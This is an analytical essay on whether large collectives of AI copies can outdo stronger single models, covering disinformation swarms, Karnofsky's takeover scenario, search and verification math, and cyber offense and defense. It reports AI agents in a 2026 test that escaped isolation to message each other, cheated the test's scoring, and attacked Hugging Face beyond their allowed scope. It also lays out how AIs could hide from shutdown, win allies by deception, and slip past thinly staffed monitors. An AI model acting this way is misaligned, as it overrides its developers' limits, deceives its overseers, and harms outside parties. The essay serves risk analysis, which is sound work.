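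They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older botnets mostly repeated the same text on a schedule. A swarm could study a community before joining it, write in its slang and stay for months. It might also test many versions of a message and keep the ones people respond to.

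The main mechanism is false consensus. People's opinions often depend more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. If 50 strangers in different forums independently reach the same conclusion, that is some reason to take it seriously. But if one operator runs all 50 accounts, their agreement is worth no more than a single opinion, and readers can't easily tell. Each message then has more effect as the number of accounts grows, at least for a while, so the formula $nv$ would underestimate the swarm's total effect.

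This argument is plausible, but Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and don't report an experiment on a swarm. They attribute the limits of the 2016 Russian operation partly to the cost and slowness of human workers, which AI could overcome. AI would certainly make posting cheaper, but it is less clear that it would have made the audience less concentrated. For that, the swarm would have to get into communities that human propagandists failed to reach and persuade people there to pay attention.

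A larger swarm is also easier to detect in one respect. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and each new account gives them more to compare. AI accounts can vary their language and posting times much better than old bots, but copies of one model share habits, as they shared errors in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation experiment. Platforms can also make accounts harder to create, for example by requiring proof that a human is behind each one, but attackers may hijack verified accounts, and many people online lack identification.

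Limited attention doesn't protect people against some uses of a swarm. In a harassment campaign, thousands of AI personas might attack one journalist or election official until the victim withdraws from public life. The operator wants to use up the target's attention, and one person has very little of it. Propagandists may also write for machines. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently to get them into the text developers use to train AI models. Repetition that would bore human readers doesn't stop software from collecting the text, though developers can filter out the duplicates.

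At the extreme, coordinated messages casting doubt on courts and election commissions might lead people to accept a government postponing an election or rejecting its result. Easily produced messages could in this way help someone seize power, but they wouldn't be enough. Somebody already in office would have to make the decision and get officials and security forces to carry it out.

### Karnofsky's population argument

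Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same additive reasoning to labour in general. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they all tried to, leaving aside whether they would want to. He thinks systems with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough if there were as many of them as there are people, whereas Bostrom and others had described a superintelligent system that outwits everyone.

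He starts from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. If training takes $C$ operations and one copy needs $f$ operations per second, the same computing power can run

$$N = \frac{C}{fT}$$

copies for $T$ seconds each. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power it would take to develop AI that could transform the economy. With $C = 10^{30}$ and $f = 10^{14}$, there is enough for $10^{16}$ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. So the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves.

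The population of copies could then grow. Each copy can do whatever a skilled person can do remotely, so some could work as programmers, scientists and traders and spend their earnings on more hardware, while others look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks the population might quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

Next, the AIs would need somewhere to run without being switched off. They might win over human allies with money, deception or threats and have them rent servers and property, or they might secretly use a company's computers while appearing to do its work. From there, they could buy more hardware, develop weapons and build robots. They might also hack existing military equipment and take it over. Eventually they would have enough to overpower human armies.

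No copy in this scenario has an idea that a clever human couldn't have. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if the attackers were no cleverer than we are.

The comparison is persuasive about the scale of the threat, but Karnofsky acknowledges that his scenario is speculative. He assumes that the AIs coordinate against humans and that each has the full range of human intellectual skills. A model that a developer has judged to be below threshold would have important weaknesses, so the scenario does not describe a million copies of such a model.

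### If the members lack a skill

Suppose a takeover requires a quantity $q_k$ of each of several kinds of work, such as earning money, recruiting allies, writing software and planning a campaign. If one instance supplies $v_k$ of kind $k$ while working on it, and the instances can divide up the work, the number needed is

$$n = \sum_k \frac{q_k}{v_k}.$$

A model that earns money at a tenth of a human's pace needs ten times as many copies for that part. But if $v_k$ is zero for any kind of work, no number of copies is enough. Output adds up within each kind of work, but the whole plan is a weak-link task because it needs every kind.

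Karnofsky's argument holds up best where it depends on quantity. A collective that is good at programming and correspondence but poor at strategy could still earn a lot of money and write to many people. It would do worse at choosing a safe moment to act or keeping a plan secret for months, because combining many poor judgements doesn't produce a good one.

Current models are uneven in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that one of its models could work on tasks that take a skilled human at least 16 hours, close to the longest that the evaluation organisation METR could measure. But Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, as of August 2026, Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area of Anthropic's research that the company measured. Full autonomy would include noticing a problem and working out what to do about it without human involvement. In 26%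 of the work, Claude could complete most of a task, but a person gave it the goal and supervised.

Models that lack strategic judgement are much more dangerous when a person with bad intentions can supply it. Rulers and conspirators normally need many people to read reports, watch opponents and run offices, and some of those people refuse, leak information or work slowly. AI instances might replace much of that workforce while a small human group makes the strategic decisions and provides the legal authority. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while humans keep control of the direction. Anthropic warns that this could enable authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation.

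### What a large population would cost

Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes little computing power. Reasoning models, developed since he made his estimate, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and use far more computing power per answer. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as he assumed, the same hardware would support about 3 million copies instead of 300 million. That would still be a workforce about the size of the US armed forces.

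Prices from 2026 give a rough check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, or $197,000 a year for an agent working around the clock. The table applies that rate to larger numbers of agents.

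| Agents running all year | Cost at $22.50 an hour |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | $5.9 billion |
| 1 million | $197 billion |
| 300 million | $59 trillion |

The last figure is around half of what the world economy produces in a year, so nobody could run Karnofsky's population at this price. A large state, or perhaps a few companies, could afford a million agents. But the rate comes from a single project and may include the cost of the agents' experiments. Simpler work, such as chatting with voters, should be much cheaper.

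The first row is close to what already exists. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000. Anthropic probably pays much less than $22.50 an hour for them, but one company was still running a workforce as large as a small city's for ordinary business reasons. Karnofsky's initial population would be 10,000 times larger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, which would close that gap in four years if each instance didn't need more computing power.

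More capable models may well need more computing power per copy. R&D World reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research, up from 24.7% for its predecessor, but that the gains "come at a cost in tokens" (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between running more copies and letting each one think for longer. Chips are also in short supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appeared in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A group that suddenly wanted millions more copies would have to compete with other buyers for that capacity.

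Karnofsky would presumably reply that the AIs can earn enough to cover their costs. If an instance costs $22.50 an hour and earns $45, it can fund itself and a second instance, so the population can keep doubling without outside money. The cost objection therefore fails as long as the work is worth more than the computing power it uses. But millions of new programmers would drive down the price of programming and drive up the price of chips, and the population would stop growing when an extra instance only just covered its cost. The AIs could avoid the expense by stealing computing power, but large thefts are easier to notice.

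### Organising the workers

Hundreds of millions of workers are of little use if nobody can organise them. Karnofsky says little about this beyond noting that AIs could open email accounts and write to one another. Handing work over between instances could add considerable overhead. Copies have the advantages over human staff that Tomašev and colleagues list, but these are hard to measure at such a scale.

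Anthropic's 30,000 agents show that a company can find useful work for many instances. They don't show that so many can pursue one plan, because employees give them many separate tasks. The nine agents in the safety project are a better example of a collective. They proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the group was small, and people had chosen the problem.

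The main bottleneck at Anthropic has been human reviewers, who, according to The Decoder, can't check code as fast as the AI writes it. A hostile collective of AI copies wouldn't wait for human approval, so it wouldn't face this limit, but it would have to catch its own mistakes.

The same shortage of people also weakens human review as a safeguard. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions at Anthropic in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. If instances began to organise against their developer, the first warning would probably have to come from another AI system. Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would be enough in any case. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people start fighting very quickly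 once they think they can win together.

### Servers, soldiers and factories

Humans control the power stations, data centres and most of the weapons, and they could switch off the servers that AI runs on. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects humans themselves to spread AI throughout the economy, perhaps including vehicles, robots and military drones. By then, shutting it all down would be very disruptive. If humans kept AI to a small number of machines, one escaped instance could rent or hack other computers and copy itself onto them.

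His answer depends heavily on winning human allies. Hackenburg and colleagues' results give it some support, but changing a stranger's view of a policy or getting 21 pence for charity is much easier than persuading someone to betray their country. Approaching many people might make up for that difficulty. If only one person in 100,000 would agree to help, approaching ten million would produce 100 helpers.

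But it would also leave 9,999,900 people who had refused. If one in a thousand went to the police or the press, that would be about 10,000 reports. More copies would increase allies and refusals at the same rate, so they wouldn't help keep the plan secret. The AIs would do better to hide what they are and ask for small, innocent-looking favours, such as renting an office. That reduces the risk, but it also limits what each ally will knowingly do.

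Another reply to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group will be able to dominate. He thinks this fails if AIs with different owners side with one another against humans, because then only the number of AIs and what they control matter. Copies of the same model might side with one another, and the agents that joined the break-in at Hugging Face readily went along with their peers. Expecting the same of models that rival companies have trained for different purposes requires a further assumption. If some of those models stayed loyal, the defenders would have a large AI workforce too.

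Physical equipment is the hardest part to multiply. A million instances can design drones at the same time, but a factory that makes a hundred a day won't make more until someone expands it or builds another. Hacking existing weapons would avoid that wait, and more copies would help by raising the chance of finding a flaw, since one may be enough.

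## Tasks where one success is enough: searching for proofs and security holes

If a thousand instances search for a proof or for a security flaw in a program and one succeeds, the other 999 waste only computing power. On strong-link tasks like these, many mediocre attempts can sometimes replace one good one, and a short formula gives the number needed.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

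$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds is small, a model needs about $0.69/p$ attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance. A model with a tenth of another model's chance per attempt can therefore match it by making ten times as many attempts.

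An attempt often has a tiny chance of success because many steps all have to go right. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives a crude example. If a maths problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and 709 attempts give even odds of at least one success. By the same arithmetic, 20 steps would take about 727,000 attempts and 30 steps about 744 million. Extra copies can therefore make up for unreliability on short problems, but soon can't as problems get longer, unless somebody can check the steps along the way.

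This makes it hard for a developer to rule out a success by a large group. If $m$ attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about $3/m$, since a chance of that size would produce such a run of failures 5% of the time. A thousand failures are therefore consistent with a chance of 0.3%, at which a million copies would almost certainly succeed. To show in this way that a million copies together had less than a 5% chance of success, the developer would need about 60 million failed attempts. In practice, it would have to rely on something other than a count of failures.

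### Early results with repeated attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now long out of date. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

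The weaker model could also be cheaper. The DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults with five attempts at each, for about $11 in total, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24% with one attempt at each, for $39. A developer that tests only one attempt per task could therefore underestimate what a user with a small budget can get out of the model.

Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. But eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts, which is about as close as an experiment can come to showing that their chance of success was zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

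One of the Pythia models did much better at mathematics, where its coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%. That figure may be inflated, because many of the answers are short numbers that a model with 10,000 tries could sometimes hit by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions and found more than 90% of the reasoning sound, but these solutions came from a better model working on easier problems.

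They also found that coverage after $k$ attempts often followed a curve of the form

$$c \approx \exp(ak^b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the data. Since coverage rises with $k$ and can't exceed 100%, both have to be negative, and the curve then approaches 100% if one extends it far enough. Taken literally, it would mean that enough copies of these models could solve everything in the test. The Pythia results are one reason not to take it literally, and experiments on harder problems supply another.

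### Copies that fail together

The formula for $P$ goes wrong if one puts in a model's average success rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half of the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is 5%, and a $p$ of 5% gives a 99.4% chance of success within 100 attempts. But the model will actually solve half of the problems and stay there. In general, if problem $j$ has its own chance $p_j$, the expected share of $M$ problems solved is

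$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_j)^n\right],$$

which levels off at the share of problems where $p_j$ is above zero, the limit that Fortuna and Bertalanič described. Because copies share blind spots, a problem that defeats one of them tends to defeat the others.

Epoch AI saw this levelling off when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated to guess. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Doubling from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while doubling from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, but it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, although it couldn't rule out very slow growth without a limit.

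Using different models helped less than one might expect. Together, all the runs that Epoch AI had collected from several developers' models solved 57% of the problems. Most of these problems were solved by more than one model or group of runs, and the 32 GPT-5 runs added only one that no other run had solved. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other system did. It was the only one of these systems that could search the web, so a different tool seems to have added more variety than a different developer.

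Two runs of GPT-5 Pro show how unequal its chances of solving different problems are. It solved six of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier in one run, and six in a second run with a different set-up. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs solved eight different problems in total, so GPT-5 Pro solved four of them both times. If every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance of being solved, the two runs would have shared fewer than one on average.

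The 2025 ceiling has two weaknesses. Some of the problems were faulty, and a correct solution is marked wrong if the expected answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The ceiling also applied only to the models of the time. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier, though OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to part of it. A better model helped far more here than extra runs of the old one had.

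Evaluators have begun to study how much a test result depends on the number of tries. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, in fields including cybersecurity. Repeated submissions helped on most of them, while the value of parallel attempts varied by benchmark. Tests with a fixed budget also understated the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. The benefit of extra attempts measured on an old model may therefore not be the same for newer ones.

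### The best of many attempts

Many results are better or worse, and not simply right or wrong. A group may want the most convincing forged letter or the fastest program, and then it matters how far the best attempt rises above the average. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected best of $n$ independent attempts then lies this far above the average:

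| Attempts | Best attempt, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

The first thousand attempts gain 3.2 standard deviations, and the next 999,000 gain only about 1.6 more. Doubling the gain from the first thousand would take more than ten billion attempts. A bell curve thins out ever faster towards its ends, so each further improvement of the same size is rarer than the last by a growing factor.

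If a model's essays score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 5, the best of a thousand should score about 76 and the best of a million about 84. A better model that averages 85 would do as well with a single essay. This is the main reason to expect a more capable system to outperform many copies of a weaker one on graded work.

This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, however. If a few attempts are worth vastly more than the rest, as may be true of business ideas, extra attempts help much more. Under one standard distribution, a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the best result grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so a million attempts would find something about a thousand times as valuable as a typical one. It is hard to know which distribution applies to a given task, because telling them apart requires data on extreme results, which people rarely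 see.

### Recognising a success

Some successes are much easier to verify than others. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, and an attacker can try an exploit on his own copy of the software. In both cases, one right answer among a million wrong ones is easy to find. But nobody can test a million theories about why a country's economy stopped growing, and a correct one may look no better than the rest.

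The rarer the successes, the more accurate the check has to be. Suppose one attempt in a million is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. A million attempts then produce about one right answer and 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so an answer that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being right. A checker that is good enough for one attempt can therefore be useless for a million, because false acceptances have to be rarer than successes for the search to be useful.

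Brown and colleagues' experiments show how much a group loses without a good checker. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts by a Llama model from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to choose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with another AI model that scored the answers. With the same increase in attempts, the share of problems their best method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting misses correct answers that are rare, because it picks the most common answer.

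Voters who share their mistakes make this worse. If the errors of $N$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$, their combined judgement is only as reliable as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. However many voters join, this number can't rise above $1/\rho$. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of an AI mathematics competition, gives the example of a correlation of 0.3, at which eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Its remedy was to give each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, but this didn't help. A stronger model did.

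The correlation can be much higher than 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on its estimation problems, the errors of two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Errors from two different models still had a correlation of 0.591. These figures apply to averaging and voting. They don't limit a search with a perfect checker in the same way, because one unusual answer out of a million is enough if it is right.

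Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The 98.4% must be partly luck, since 15 guesses will often include the right option, but luck can't so easily explain the best model's lead over the vote.

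A collective might instead appoint some of its members as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones because they shared errors, so even a unanimous verdict was weaker evidence than it looked. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two. Both studies compared AI verdicts with human opinions about text, where the right answer is sometimes debatable. AI judges may well do better on computer code, but the group can usually check code by running it.

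Automatic checks are not perfect either. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. For proofs, the remaining weak point is the statement of the problem. Lean's check removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A large search makes such gaps more serious, because more attempts make it more likely that one will pass the check without solving the problem.

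### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is a good test of repeated search because the problems are hard and a computer can check the proofs. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

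*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the safeguards against cheating. Each model worked in one sealed environment, and a checking program examined its proof in another. The program accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the stated problem and added no assumptions.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, and reports that it solved five problems in all. The totals below include the official run.

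| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Extra attempts clearly helped with the last two problems, which Astra would probably have missed with a single try. But Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the five problems in the table, and in none of 172 attempts at 56 others. The table includes only solved problems, which slightly inflates the success rate for the five, but a gap that large can't be mostly luck, so Astra must have had either a good chance of solving a problem or a very small one.

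Whether a larger group would succeed depends heavily on how small the chance of success per attempt is. Two to five failures are too few to estimate that chance for any one problem, but the 172 failures together suggest that the average was below about 2%. If the chance was 1%, then 300 attempts at a problem, at $300 each, would give a 95% chance of a solution for roughly $90,000. If it was one in a million, the same 95% chance would cost about $900 million. Epoch AI's own extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, so even a modest increase in attempts is expensive for this kind of work.

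The zeros for the other four models are weaker evidence than they look, because each model tried each problem only once. Sixty-eight failures are compatible with an average success rate of about 4% per try. Nobody has shown that a thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would fail on all of these problems. The proofs also had to be in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. For one earlier Erdős result, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code. A model may therefore have found the right argument but run out of money before it could formalize it.

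Copies of Astra sometimes found different arguments for the same problem, at least when the problem was well within the model's reach. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. The two solutions to problem 1 seem to be essentially the same. A later section discusses whether this kind of variety extends to real breakthroughs.

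These results are already out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. But a list of solutions doesn't show how likely each attempt was to work. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, complains about AI mathematics in general that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can tell whether a new model had a good chance of solving these problems on each attempt or whether its developer tried an enormous number of times.

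### One opening for the attacker, every opening for the defender

An attacker needs only one usable way into a computer system, while a defender who wants to keep everybody out has to close every way in. So the attacker's task is strong-link and the defender's is weak-link. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender has a 99% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

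An attacker gains even more if he doesn't care whom he attacks, because he can spread his copies over thousands of organisations and concentrate on whichever turns out to be weakest. Mathematicians can benefit similarly if they don't need to solve a particular problem. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, chosen only because somebody had already translated them into Lean. It settled nine, even though its success rate was under 3%.

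Defenders can run the same search first, because they usually have the source code and can start before the software is on sale. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* argues that the model's ability to find unknown flaws can help defenders repair them, but acknowledges that the same ability requires stronger safeguards.

This works very well against flaws that are fairly easy to find. If an attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, 10,000 attempts by the defender will almost certainly find it. Rare flaws are much harder to eliminate. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being found per attempt. The defender searches first and repairs what it finds, and then an attacker makes 10,000 attempts.

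| Defender's attempts | Flaws left, on average | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 63% |
| 1 million | 37 | 31% |
| 5 million | 0.7 | 0.7% |

A defender who searches only as hard as the attacker gains almost nothing here, because the two searches will probably find different flaws. The defender has to search hundreds of times as hard. A large software company might be able to afford that, especially since one search protects all its customers, but a volunteer who maintains a free program probably couldn't.

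Shared blind spots limit a collective on other tasks, but here they help the defender. If both sides use the same model, neither can find a flaw that the model cannot find, so the defender only needs to find and fix the flaws it can. The defender is at risk again if the attacker gets a better or different model, or if the defender gets a new model later than the attacker does.

After a defender finds a flaw, somebody also has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it, whereas an attacker can use a flaw as soon as he finds it. AI can speed up writing the repair, but it can do less to speed up installation, for example at a hospital that can't switch off its machines for an update.

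Attackers have a difficulty of their own when they can't practise in private. Every failed attempt on somebody else's live system may set off an alarm. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the operation by alerting the defender with probability $d$, the chance of getting in before the alarm is

$$\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $d$ at 1%, this comes to about 9%, and sending more copies doesn't increase it. The formula assumes that one alarm stops all the copies, which may be optimistic if they work from many places. Still, good monitoring can create a risk that a failed attempt, which would otherwise have no consequences, ends the search. Even after getting in, the attacker has to complete a long operation, which is a weak-link task.

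### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest known case of AI agents searching together for a way into a real company's systems. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

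On 8 July, OpenAI began testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents. A large share of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a practice target, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to cheat the test's scoring, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face in search of clues. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

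The attack shows how one success can serve a whole group. On 10 July a single agent discovered something that gave the others a starting point, and posted it for everyone. Early the next day, the same agent found a first weakness. Another agent repeated the result and posted its own version, and hundreds of agents then dropped what they were doing and took it up. That afternoon a third agent got much further, and the others again built on its work. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board in this period, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

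The agents were therefore not making independent attempts, and the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ understates what such a group can do. Epoch AI's ten-step problem shows how large the difference could be. If each agent starts from the beginning and has a 50% chance at every step, the group needs 1,024 attempts on average for one complete success. If agents can recognise a correct step and post it, the next agent starts from there, and the group needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. The clicking dials gave the same advantage in the lock example, which also depended on recognising a correct step. Here, the second agent provided that check by reproducing the first weakness before hundreds of others relied on it.

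The group also divided its work. One agent acted as a coordinator, sent out hundreds of assignments and complained about duplicated effort. While it was active, it accounted for about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that received work from it often passed parts on to others, and 9 of 30 agents chosen at random had work that traced back to it. Some agents maintained shared tools. They also made up signals for "stop" and "hold", although coordination sometimes failed and ended in quarrels.

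Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One reason was that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks and passed on what they learned. A lone agent can't easily do this, because it may not survive the experiment to use the result. Copies suit this role because losing one does the group little harm.

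This is probably the best evidence so far that a collective can do more than its members, but it has important limits. The milestones that Wijk and colleagues list come from the wider project on the message board and don't include the break-in at Hugging Face, so one agent might still have managed the break-in alone. The two agents behind the main finds may also have been lucky or had a better starting point than the rest.

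The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. It was also a copy of one of the models that had taken part. The investigators could check only samples by hand.

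Their judgement about a lone agent is an expert estimate, since nobody ran the comparison. A proper test would give one agent the group's total computing budget in a sealed copy of the same environment and measure how far it got. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the internal model because they had no access to it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either.

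## Tasks where every step must succeed: long attacks and biological weapons

One lucky copy can find a way into a company's network for a whole group, but that rarely completes an attack. The attacker still has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the data. This makes the attack a weak-link task, in which a single step the attacker can't complete makes the others useless.

The economist Michael Kremer modelled such work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although almost everything else on board worked. In its simplest form, if $k$ steps each succeed with probability $p$, independently of one another, the whole task succeeds with probability

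$$P = p^k.$$

Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones in the same job. If that were true of AI instances, a large group would hardly be better at weak-link tasks than a single instance. But instances can often try again after a failure, and how much this helps depends largely on whether they start over or repeat only the failed step.

### One chain of 32 steps

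Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each of them 90% of the time.

| How the copies work | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.4% |
| 20 independent attempts, each from the beginning | 50% |
| Up to two checked tries at each step | 72% |
| Up to three checked tries at each step | 97% |
| Any of these, if one step has no chance of success | 0% |

The figure for 20 attempts comes from the single-success formula in the previous section. With up to $r$ checked tries at each step, the chance is

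$$P = \left[1-(1-p)^r\right]^k.$$

Retrying single steps also takes far less work than repeating the whole task. With up to three tries per step, the copies need only about 36 tries on average, out of a maximum of 96, because most steps succeed the first time. Twenty full attempts take 640 steps, or about 190 if each attempt stops at its first failure. Longer chains don't need many more tries per step. With 1,000 steps, up to five tries at each would still give a 99% chance of success.

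Real steps vary in difficulty. If 31 steps each have a 90% chance of success per try and one has a 1% chance, allowing three tries at every step gives about a 3% chance of completing the whole task. Allowing 300 tries at the hard step alone raises that to 92%. A collective should therefore put most of its copies on the hardest step, and an evaluator assessing the collective's abilities should identify that step.

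This assumes that the copies notice each failure, have the time and resources for another try, and still have the chance to make one. If a check misses one failure in ten, the copies will sometimes build on a broken step. Three tries per step then give a 69% chance of success instead of 97%, and allowing more tries barely helps. A program that crashes can run again in seconds, while a failed laboratory culture may take weeks to replace. Some steps, such as a rocket launch or a login that alerts a guard, allow no second try.

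Retrying also helps only if failures are partly a matter of luck. Suppose a model always succeeds at nine-tenths of the steps it might face and always fails at the rest. Its average success rate is still 90%, and a 32-step attack still has a 3.4% chance of containing no step the model always fails, but retrying no longer improves those odds.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

If every minute of work carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, a task that is twice as long succeeds with the square of the probability. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this prediction with data from METR, which had timed humans on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and recorded how often AI agents completed them. He used the formula for radioactive decay,

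$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

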